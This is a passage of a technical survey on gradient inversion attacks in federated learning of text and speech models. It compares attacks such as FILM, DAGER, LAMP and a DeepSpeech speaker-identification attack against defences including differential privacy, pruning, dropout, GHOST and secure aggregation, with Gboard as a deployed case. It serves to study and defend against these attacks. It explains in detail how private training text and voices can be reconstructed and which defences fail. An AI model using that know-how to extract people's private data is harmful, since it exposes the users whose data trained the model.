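When the threshold C is 1, clipping scales the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). Without this limit, a contribution could be too large for noise of a fixed size to hide.

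The guarantee holds whatever the attacker does with the output, so a better search or a stronger language model can't weaken it. But this version covers only one example at a time, so someone who types the same secret into fifty messages gets much less protection. The client also has to add the noise itself, because a server that adds it after collecting the updates has already seen the clean ones.

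### Noise against attacks on text

Gupta and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DP-SGD on batches of 16 Wikipedia sentences and tested the first stage of FILM, which lists the words in the batch. The noise makes every row of the embedding gradient non-zero, so the attacker looks for rows with an entry too large to be noise. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| ε | Perplexity | Tokens found | Listed tokens that were right |
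|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 11.46 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 11.98 | 49% | 97% |
| 10 | 12.86 | 17% | 88% |
| 5 | 14.32 | 1% | 29% |
| 1 | 16.31 | 0% | 0% |

FILM mostly fails at an ε of 10, even though the formal privacy guarantee is still very weak at that level. This result applies only to FILM, and a better attack could recover more at the same ε.

The result also depends on the attacker's cutoff. The published formula sets it at about 3.6 times the noise's standard deviation. About one in five rows of 768 pure-noise entries would exceed that, putting thousands of absent words on the list, so the cutoff in the experiment must have been stricter. An attacker willing to accept more false words might have found more of the real ones.

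Balunović and colleagues tested LAMP against Gaussian noise without clipping, which gives no formal privacy guarantee. They attacked single CoLA sentences on BERT and scored the attack with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. They scored the classifier trained with the noise by its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

| Noise σ | Classifier | LAMP, cosine distance | LAMP, TAG's distance |
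|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.557 | 89.6 / 51.9 | 87.5 / 47.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.551 | 81.2 / 42.7 | 79.2 / 32.8 |
| 0.002 | 0.526 | 70.6 / 29.5 | 74.3 / 31.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.464 | 43.3 / 9.5 | 73.5 / 29.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.364 | 27.7 / 2.0 | 69.6 / 29.4 |

At the highest noise level, the classifier lost a third of its score, but the attacker still recovered about 70% of the words. Someone who tested only the cosine version would have concluded that the noise worked. The cosine version is probably more sensitive to noise because it gives every layer equal weight, including layers whose gradients are so small that the noise swamps them.

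Exact attacks are more fragile. Very slight noise defeats DAGER's span test, though TIGER's continuous search tolerates some of it.

### Noise against attacks on speech

Dang and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of DP-SGD noise that would stop their attack from identifying speakers. They set the clipping norm C to 100 and measured DeepSpeech's word error rate on both the clean and the harder LibriSpeech recordings.

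| σ | Correct speaker ranked first | Word error, clean | Word error, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 34% | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| 0.0001 | 21.5% | 14.9% | 37.6% |
| 0.0005 | 2.3% | 15.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 19.6% | 45.3% |

Hiding the speaker's identity nearly doubled the error rate on clean speech. The attack compares gradients by cosine distance, which ignores their length, so clipping alone would not have helped.

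A σ of 0.001 adds noise of 0.1 to each entry of the gradient. Across DeepSpeech's 47 million weights, that noise has a total length of nearly 700, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 100. DP-SGD is hard to use on large models because the noise gets longer with every weight added, while the limit on the gradient's length stays the same.

Even so, Dang and colleagues describe the formal privacy bounds at all these noise levels as near-vacuous, meaning they guarantee almost no protection. The noise stopped their attack, but a better one might still succeed.

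Shoemate and colleagues built a federated prototype with the same trade-off. To keep training fast, they used a small network instead of a full recogniser. The network sorts speech into 9,096 classes of sound. They trained it first on public recordings, then on three private collections, using only noisy gradients from each. One collection was half an hour of classroom speech from one person, JB. They chose JB because JB sounded so unlike the speakers in the other recordings.

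Accuracy on ordinary LibriSpeech recordings improved, though less than when the researchers pooled all the data openly. Accuracy on JB's speech was about the same as it had been without JB's data. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from the model's accuracy that JB had taken part, but the model had learned very little about how JB speaks. The researchers did not try to invert a gradient.

Each training step had an ε of 100, and the privacy loss accumulates across steps. The factor e^100 has 44 digits, so the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, and Shoemate and colleagues advise against using such values. Later work, such as *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025), studies large transformer recognisers.

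### Pruning

Pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. It also saves bandwidth, which made it attractive as a defence. Gupta and colleagues tested it on the same GPT-2 set-up.

| Entries removed | Perplexity | Tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.46 | 100% |
| 90% | 11.57 | 100% |
| 99% | 12.77 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 15.34 | 98% |
| 99.99% | 19.21 | 90% |

The list of recovered words never contained a wrong word. Pruning can't add entries to an absent word's row of the embedding gradient, and a single surviving entry is enough to reveal a word that is present. GPT-2 has about 117 million weights, so removing 99.99% of the gradient still leaves nearly 12,000 entries, while a batch of 16 sentences has at most a few hundred different words.

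Pruning is therefore a poor defence against FILM. The most extreme pruning harmed the model more than DP-SGD with an ε of 1 did, yet it hid only a tenth of the words, whereas DP-SGD hid all of them.

The evidence on the span test is harder to interpret. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed 99% of gradient entries at random and found that DAGER's ROUGE-1 changed by no more than a point on GPT-2 and three LLaMA models. The score should have collapsed, because a column of 768 numbers with only about eight left non-zero will almost never lie in the span of the token embeddings. The pruned models also had slightly lower perplexity than the undefended ones, which is odd when 99% of every gradient had been removed. Perhaps the pruning was not applied to the layers that the attack uses.

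### Dropout

Developers use dropout to prevent overfitting, so any privacy it provides is a bonus. In the tests by Dang and colleagues, it seemed to provide a lot:

| Dropout rate | Correct speaker ranked first | Word error, clean | Word error, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 11.9% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 9.2% | 25.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 27.1% |

A dropout rate of 0.2 hid the speaker completely and improved the speech recogniser. Dropout was just as effective on updates that combined several steps. For eight steps on one clip, a rate of 0.1 cut the share of speakers that the attack ranked first from 24.5% to 2%.

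Dropout does little to hinder an attacker when a plain network processes one input once. A disabled unit contributes nothing to the loss, so the gradients of its weights are all zero, and the attacker can tell which units were missing. The same isn't true of a speech recogniser, because it applies the same weights to every frame, and each frame has its own random pattern of missing units, or mask.

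Suppose one weight would receive contributions of 2, 4 and 3 from three frames. If dropout disables that weight's unit in the second frame, the client sends 2 + 3 = 5 instead of 9. An attacker can't tell from the 5 alone that a contribution is missing, or which frame it belonged to. The gradient would be zero only if dropout disabled the unit in every frame, and at a dropout rate of 0.1 the chance of that over 125 frames is 10⁻¹²⁵. Transformers share weights across tokens in the same way.

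An attacker can't see the dropout mask but can search for it. GRAB does this for text and recovers most of a short sentence with dropout on. The attack on DeepSpeech did not search for the mask. It compared gradients from a complete network with one from a network with units missing, so even the true recording would not have matched. The 0.8% figure therefore shows that dropout defeats an attacker who ignores it.

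GRAB's approach would be harder to apply to speech. GRAB improves its mask by gradient descent, whereas the attack on DeepSpeech searches by trial and error and already takes hours for a short clip. Adding a mask for every frame would give it many more unknowns to find. A faster attack on a recogniser with an ordinary loss function might avoid this practical obstacle.

### Frozen embeddings

Freezing the embedding table, as Gupta and colleagues proposed, stops FILM from listing the words. They measured the cost as a change in GPT-2's perplexity:

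| | Wikipedia: trainable | Wikipedia: frozen | Enron: trainable | Enron: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 11.40 | 11.48 | 7.09 | 7.30 |
| Trained from scratch | 27.31 | 118.69 | 15.16 | 69.17 |

Freezing the embeddings of a pre-trained model does little harm to its performance, because they already represent the words well. A model trained from scratch starts with random embeddings, so freezing them forces the rest of the network to work with random vectors permanently.

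Gupta and colleagues said that without the word list an attacker could do no better than search the whole vocabulary, which was true of FILM but not of later attacks. DAGER uses the attention layers' gradients instead, and GRAB and FedSpy-LLM recovered text in tests with the embedding table frozen. Freezing the table is still worthwhile with a pre-trained model, since it has little downside and removes the easiest leak.

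### Attacks that learn the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that someone designed for undefended gradients and then adjusted slightly. Wu and colleagues argued in 2022 that such tests give a false sense of security, and built an attack that adapts to the defence automatically. It works as follows:

1. The server collects text or images similar to the client's.
2. It computes their gradients on the current shared model and applies the client's defence to them.
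3. It trains a second network to predict the original data from the defended gradients.
4. It feeds the client's real update into that network.

The attacker has to know which defence the client uses but doesn't have to work out how to undo it. BERT's gradient has about 110 million entries, too many to feed into the second network directly, so the attack randomly assigns each entry to one of a much smaller number of bins and sums the entries in each bin. For batches, the attack scores the predictions in whichever order fits best.

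Wu and colleagues tested their attack against three defences: noise, pruning of 99% of the entries, and sign compression, which turns a gradient such as (0.3, −2, 0.01) into (1, −1, 1). On small images with noise of σ = 0.1, which earlier researchers had considered safe, their attack's mean squared error was as low as 0.012. Gradient matching attacks had errors close to or above 0.1 under the defences. On text, Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks, with and without defences, for models trained to classify CoLA sentences or predict the next word on WikiText.

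The comparison predates DAGER, so it no longer shows which attack is strongest on undefended text. The method also requires the server to have suitable training data. The second network learns to invert the gradients of one version of the shared model, so it would probably need retraining as that model changes. Some of what it returns may reflect its own training data instead of the client's data.

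A differential privacy guarantee with a small ε limits how much any attack can recover, even if the attacker knows about the defence. Pruning, dropout and freezing layers provide no such guarantee, so each has to be tested against an attacker who knows that the client is using it.

### GHOST: training on substitute words

GHOST, a defence that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the text instead of the gradient. Before training, the client replaces every token with another whose embedding is nearby but whose meaning is supposed to differ. The method takes the token's 70 nearest neighbours and rejects likely synonyms, which are those that share a dictionary form with the original, have it among their own nearest neighbours, or have too many neighbours in common with it. It then chooses the remaining tokens that change the model's internal vectors least.

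In the paper's example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". On GPT-2 and three LLaMA models, the defence reduced DAGER's ROUGE-1 scores from between 87 and 100 to between 2 and 8.

With the span test, the attack can still recover the text that the client trained on. The scores are low because that text is now the substitute, which shares hardly any words with the original. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to reverse the substitution. ROUGE also doesn't count near-synonyms as matches, and a reader of the example could still guess that something had ended after a period of tension.

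Feng and colleagues tested attackers who had the complete substitute text and knew every setting. Such an attacker can list the possible originals for each substitute and pick one by similarity, or train a language model to translate the substitute text back. The highest ROUGE-1 score among the five strategies tested was 29. None of them used a language model to search the lists for the most natural sentence, as FILM does with its word list. That seems the obvious next attack, and it might do considerably better.

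The defence has no formal privacy guarantee. The paper proves a theorem about it, but the theorem only limits how much the substitute gradients can differ from the original ones, so substitutes identical to the originals would satisfy it.

The loss in performance varies a lot between models. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 82% with BERT-base, but only from 94% to 92% with the large version of DeBERTa, a newer encoder. GPT-2's perplexity on Enron emails rose from 11.05 to 19.12, a larger relative increase than DP-SGD with an ε of 1 caused on Wikipedia. The worst result was for LLaMA-2 13B on news, where perplexity rose from 3.30 to 58.65.

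### Gradient Mirage: a defence for split learning

*Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defends a related system called split learning. The client keeps the first and last layers of a language model, and the server holds and trains the middle ones. For each token, the client sends back a gradient showing how the server's output should change. These gradients are easier to attack than a federated update because they arrive separately for each text and token instead of summed. The attacker searches for the labels that would produce these gradients, and in next-token prediction those labels are the text itself.

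The client makes three changes to the gradient before sending it:

- It computes the gradient from only some of the tokens, while its own last layers still learn from all of them.
- It multiplies each token's loss by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000, and later divides the gradient for its first layers by the average.
- It turns the gradient in a random direction near the original one without changing its length.

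The table gives the attack's ROUGE-L and the model's perplexity for LLaMA-3 8B, trained on coding instructions, questions about everyday physics, and school mathematics problems.

| Defence | Coding | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 4.44 | 99 / 7.40 | 100 / 10.59 |
| Pruning 70% | 100 / 5.29 | 96 / 11.50 | 100 / 12.23 |
| Gradient Mirage, ε = 1,024 | 35 / 4.42 | 45 / 7.19 | 36 / 10.50 |
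| Gradient Mirage, ε = 512 | 20 / 4.45 | 21 / 7.40 | 11 / 10.64 |

On this model, the defence barely affected performance. On DeepSeek's 7B model, however, it raised perplexity on coding from 4.38 to 5.30. Training only the client's last layers, which requires sending no gradient, gave 5.44, so sending the protected gradient improved perplexity by only 0.14.

The ε here bounds how well an observer can distinguish two gradient directions, unlike the ε of DP-SGD. The likelihoods of two directions can differ by a factor of up to e^(ε × angle), where the angle between them is in radians, so the bound loosens as the angle grows. At an ε of 512, two directions one degree apart can differ in likelihood by a factor of about 7,600. The definition does not directly limit how well an observer can infer whether a given sentence was in the data.

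The combination of changes protects the text in practice. Without the random multipliers, ROUGE-L on coding at an ε of 1,024 rose from 35 to 71. Miao and colleagues also tested an attacker who estimates the overall scale of the gradient, but the estimate hardly helped. That attacker did not try to work out which tokens the client had left out. The selection of tokens rotates so that each one counts at least once in three passes over the data, and an attacker who combined the passes might learn more than from any one of them.

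The defence would probably need changes to work in federated learning. Leaving a token out of the loss doesn't remove it from the context used to predict later tokens, so its vector still enters the attention layers' gradients. Multiplying the losses by positive numbers doesn't normally change the span of those gradients. Of the three changes, only the random turn would likely disturb a span test, and TIGER's results on noisy gradients suggest a small disturbance might not be enough.

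## How the test conditions compare with federated systems in use

In most published tests, the attacker has one client's update, which the client computed in a single training step and sent without added noise. Federated systems in use often differ, and some of the differences protect clients much more than others.

### What the tests assume

The table covers attackers who only observe. Each of them sees one client's update by itself.

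| Attack | Batch size | Length known | Labels or transcript known | Weights | Local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP (Balunović and colleagues) | 1–4 | Yes | Yes | Pre-trained | 1, with one test of 4 |
| FILM (Gupta and colleagues) | 1–128 | Longest text only, read from the gradient | No | Pre-trained, usually trained further on the private text | 1 |
| *DAGER* | 1–128 | No | No | Pre-trained | 1, with tests of up to 20 passes |
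| *SOMP* | 1–128 | No | No | Pre-trained | 1, with a test of 20 passes |
| *TIGER* | 1–16 | Yes | No | Pre-trained | 1 |
| DeepSpeech attack (Dang and colleagues) | 1–8 | Yes | Yes | Random | 1, with tests of 2 and 8 |

Li and colleagues' attack on spoken commands was tested under easier conditions than the DeepSpeech attack. Each gradient came from one recording, every clip lasted a second, and the attacker could read the label from the gradient.

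For text, knowing the lengths and labels matters little, since the span test works without them. For speech, the attack on DeepSpeech requires the transcript. The random weights may also have helped that attack. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradients are most sensitive to the input at the start of training, which makes matching easier.

### Several local steps

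Under FedAvg, the server receives the total change in a client's weights after several steps. For the query weights of an attention layer, this change is

W_end − W_start = −η · (Z₁ᵀG₁ + Z₂ᵀG₂ + …)

Here η is the step size, Zₜ holds the token vectors that enter the layer at step t, and Gₜ is the output gradient at that step. If the token vectors stay the same from step to step, the bracket becomes Zᵀ(G₁ + G₂ + …). This has the same form as a single gradient, so the span test still works.

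If the client freezes its embeddings, the vectors entering the first layer stay the same, but those entering the second layer still drift because training changes the first block. A small step size limits the drift. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 0, 1) at one step and (1, 0.001, 1) at the next. These point in almost the same direction, so the attacker can ignore the difference. With a step size a hundred times larger, the second vector might be (1, 0.1, 1). The token then takes up two directions in the gradient, leaving fewer for rejecting wrong tokens.

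Small step sizes help the attacker, and developers normally use them to fine-tune pre-trained models because large ones can stop training from converging.

*DAGER* tested this on GPT-2 with a client that held 16 film reviews. In the standard setting, the client made ten passes over them in batches of four, for a total of 40 steps, with a step size of 0.0001. The attack still scored 95.4 on ROUGE-1. The table shows the results of changing one setting at a time.

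| Setting | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 or 20 passes | 98.4, 97.3, 95.4, 96.0 |
| Step size of 0.00005, 0.0001 or 0.0005 | 99.8, 95.4, 84.2 |
| Batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 | 93.2, 95.4, 98.6, 100 |

The step size had the largest effect, while doubling the passes from ten to twenty made almost no difference. But 16 reviews contain only about 320 tokens, well under GPT-2's limit of 768. That limit applies to all the text a client uses in a round, so a client with 100 reviews would exceed it whatever its batch size.

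Gradient matching can also work when a client takes a few training steps before sending its update. With LAMP, four steps on one sentence each leaked about as much as a single gradient from a batch of four sentences.

Dang and colleagues identified the speaker of short clips 40% of the time after one training step, 26.5% after two and 24.5% after eight. Every step used the same clip. To save computation, the researchers tried only 8 random directions per move in the multi-step attacks, instead of 128, so they caution against comparing those results directly with the one-step result. The weaker search may explain much of the drop, especially as the identification rate changed little between two steps and eight.

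Wang and Li reached the opposite conclusion in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. When they ran LAMP on weight changes instead of gradients, it failed almost completely, even after a single step. LAMP recovered the sentence "julie felt hot" perfectly from the gradient but returned "ne enchantedage" from the weight change.

This failure can't be due to missing information if the client used plain gradient descent. A gradient entry of 0.5 and a step size of 0.0001 give a weight change of 0.00005, and the attacker can recover the gradient by dividing by the step size. Perhaps the client used an optimiser that rescales each entry, or the search worked poorly with such small numbers. The tests also used single example sentences, so they are weak evidence against the results for LAMP and the span test.

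### What secure aggregation hides

With secure aggregation, the server learns the sum of many updates without seeing any of them separately. One way to do this is for each pair of clients to agree on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients want to add up the values 5, 2 and 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 100:

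| Client | Private value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 40 (with B), + 83 (with C) | 28 |
| B | 2 | − 40 (with A), + 25 (with C) | 87 |
| C | 7 | − 83 (with A), − 25 (with B) | 99 |

The numbers sent add up to 214, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 100, the correct total. The 28 from client A reveals nothing by itself, because with suitable masks it could stand for any value from 0 to 99. A real client scales and rounds the entries in its update to whole numbers, then masks each one in this way.

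The attacker still has the sum of the clients' updates. Under FedSGD, if the server weights each client by its number of examples, this sum is exactly the gradient of one large batch containing all the clients' examples. Suppose one client has a single example with a gradient of 4, and another has three examples whose gradients average 2. The weighted average is (1 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 2.5, the same as if one client held all four examples. With several local steps, the match is only approximate because the clients' model weights diverge as they train.

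How much summing the updates protects text depends on the size of the federation. If 6,500 phones each contribute ten tokens, the sum covers 65,000 tokens, far more than the width of any model in the published tests. If five hospitals each contribute eight 20-token texts, the sum covers only 800 tokens, which is slightly more than the width of GPT-2 but far less than the 4,096 of LLaMA-2 7B. In a small federation, the span test could therefore recover the text from the sum, though it wouldn't show which hospital each text came from.

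To protect individual updates, secure aggregation also needs the server and enough of the clients to follow the protocol, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). In the example, a server that controlled clients B and C could subtract their values from 14 and learn that A's is 5. A malicious server can also alter the model so that the sum reveals more, as *Decepticons* and *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning* showed.

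### Phone keyboards

Gboard is the federated system about which Google has published the most detail. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes language models that are very different from those in most attack papers. Each is a recurrent network with a single layer of 670 units and between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights, compared with about 117 million in GPT-2. The Gboard models have no attention layers, so the published span test does not apply to them directly. Training uses FedAvg, with at least 6,500 phones in each round.

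The models have an embedding table, and its gradient leaks information more easily than any other. Xu and colleagues keep the input and output tables separate because a shared table made it hard to fine-tune a pre-trained model. With separate tables and plain gradient descent, anyone who saw a single phone's update could list the words that phone had trained on. If the updates from 6,500 phones were summed, the list would probably include much of the vocabulary and not show who had used which words.

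Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty models, and for most of them Google relied on internal rules to keep individual updates private. Zhang and colleagues say that Google's service combines updates immediately, doesn't log them and gives nobody access to them. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower.

All of them have a differential privacy guarantee. The method, DP-FTRL, clips each phone's update and adds noise to the running total of updates. Unlike the usual analysis of DP-SGD, it doesn't need the server to pick phones at random, which is impractical when phones take part only while charging and on wi-fi. The guarantee covers everything on one device, not just one message.

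Google states these guarantees as ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. As with ε, a smaller ρ means stronger privacy. The table shows some of the next-word models.

| Language | Secure aggregation | Rounds | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (US) | No | 2,800 | 1.31 |
| English (US) | Yes | 1,360 | 0.25 |
| Spanish (Spain) | No | 1,900 | 0.35 |
| Spanish (Spain) | Yes | 1,750 | 0.52 |
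| Portuguese (Portugal) | No | 530 | 1.86 |

The differential privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone can take part in training and how many rounds pass between its turns, so models for languages with few users tend to have weaker guarantees. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty models with these guarantees by 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. At an ε of 13.69, ignoring δ, one user's data could make an outcome nearly 900,000 times as likely.

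These guarantees make it harder for another client to extract a user's text from the shared model, but they don't hide an update from the server, which adds the noise only after combining the updates. A phone also has to wait between one and six days before taking part again, so it can't collect the models from consecutive rounds that Shrikanth and colleagues' attack requires.

Google has since changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. Only approved programs running in secure hardware can decrypt the data, and outsiders can inspect those programs. The operator sees only what the programs release, so it has no individual gradients to invert. In a live test, an English model trained this way performed as well as the previous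 one on measures such as typing speed, with a ρ of 0.215, down from 0.641.

The new system moves the risk to the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses. An attacker who broke it could read the text directly, without having to reconstruct it.

Meta has taken a similar step. Its Papaya system computes gradients on the phone but combines them in secure hardware.

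### Voice systems

Google has also trained keyword spotters, which listen for phrases that wake a voice assistant. Hard, Partridge and colleagues first worked with large simulations (*Training Keyword Spotting Models on Non-IID Data with Federated Learning*, 2020), then trained a model on real users' devices and deployed it on phones (*Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*, 2022).

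Federated training of voice models on phones is the deployed use that most resembles the conditions of Li and colleagues' attack on one-second commands, but it differs in ways that could affect the attack. The 2020 study used SpecAugment, which blanks out random parts of a spectrogram during training, so an attacker would at best recover a spectrogram with gaps. The recordings on the phones were also unlabelled, so the 2022 system used another model's predictions as labels, filtered using signs of how users had reacted. An attacker could still try to recover the voice by matching the gradient. The guarantees published for Gboard's language models don't automatically extend to these voice models.

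The deployed example nearest to speaker recognition is the "Hey Siri" voice classifier, which the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* listed among Apple's uses of federated learning. In a 2026 paper, Daly and colleagues add that Apple's system led to models for personalised speech recognition in Siri, but they give no privacy settings for those models.

### The dispute over practical risk

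Researchers who study attacks on images disagree about why reconstruction fails in realistic settings. Valadi and colleagues, who consider reconstruction improbable in those settings, evaluated the matching objective along a straight line from a random start to the true image. At each point, they checked whether a step towards the image improved the match more than a random step of the same size. For some models it did not, so the objective would not guide a search towards the image.

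Fan and colleagues blame the search methods instead. A gradient usually has far more entries than an image has pixels, so they argue that it should normally determine the image. In their tests, an older attack on a small network stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. Real images with visible noise added had distances below 0.1, so the attack had not found the best match. Their own method matches only some of the gradient's entries and penalises dummy images that produce large gradients. They report high-quality reconstructions under conditions drawn from federated learning research and industry software.

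Each explanation could be right for some models. A unique answer may exist even when a search can't reach it by following the objective. Attacks can also fail by accident, as Valadi and colleagues found with one object detector, where the objective varied too little for the numerical precision used.

Neither argument settles the question for text. The span test doesn't use a matching objective, so it can still work when such an objective gives no direction. It needs a sufficiently precise gradient and fewer tokens than the model's width. Secure aggregation over thousands of phones combines too many tokens to meet the second condition, but a small group of organisations fine-tuning a large model may well meet both. The dispute over images applies more directly to speech, because speech features are continuous.

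Wang and Li object that earlier attacks on text were tested with dropout switched off. Turning it on at a rate of 0.1 cut the LAMP attack's ROUGE-1 score from 73.7 to 33.3 on one film review, and from 90 to 80 on one short sentence. They conclude that dropout and weight changes already provide enough resistance, and see no immediate need for a dedicated defence.

That conclusion goes too far, because it rests on tests of LAMP alone, and GRAB later recovered most of a short sentence by searching for the dropout pattern. The objection may apply better to the span test on GPT-2, whose standard settings apply dropout to the embeddings, which would change the vectors that the attacker tests. LLaMA models don't use dropout by default, so the objection is weaker for them.

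In the Swedish heart-failure project, the possibility of gradient inversion affected a real decision. The privacy authority assessed what an attack might reveal, but Valadi and colleagues don't describe anyone carrying one out. The project also used tables of patient data, not text or speech. Of the attacks on text, Suliman and Leith's came closest to a deployed system. They extracted Gboard's actual model but trained it on sentences they chose.

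A real attack by a passive server could be very hard to detect. The attacker needs only a stored copy of the model and the update, and can analyse them at any time without sending the client anything unusual. An absence of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that no such attacks have happened.
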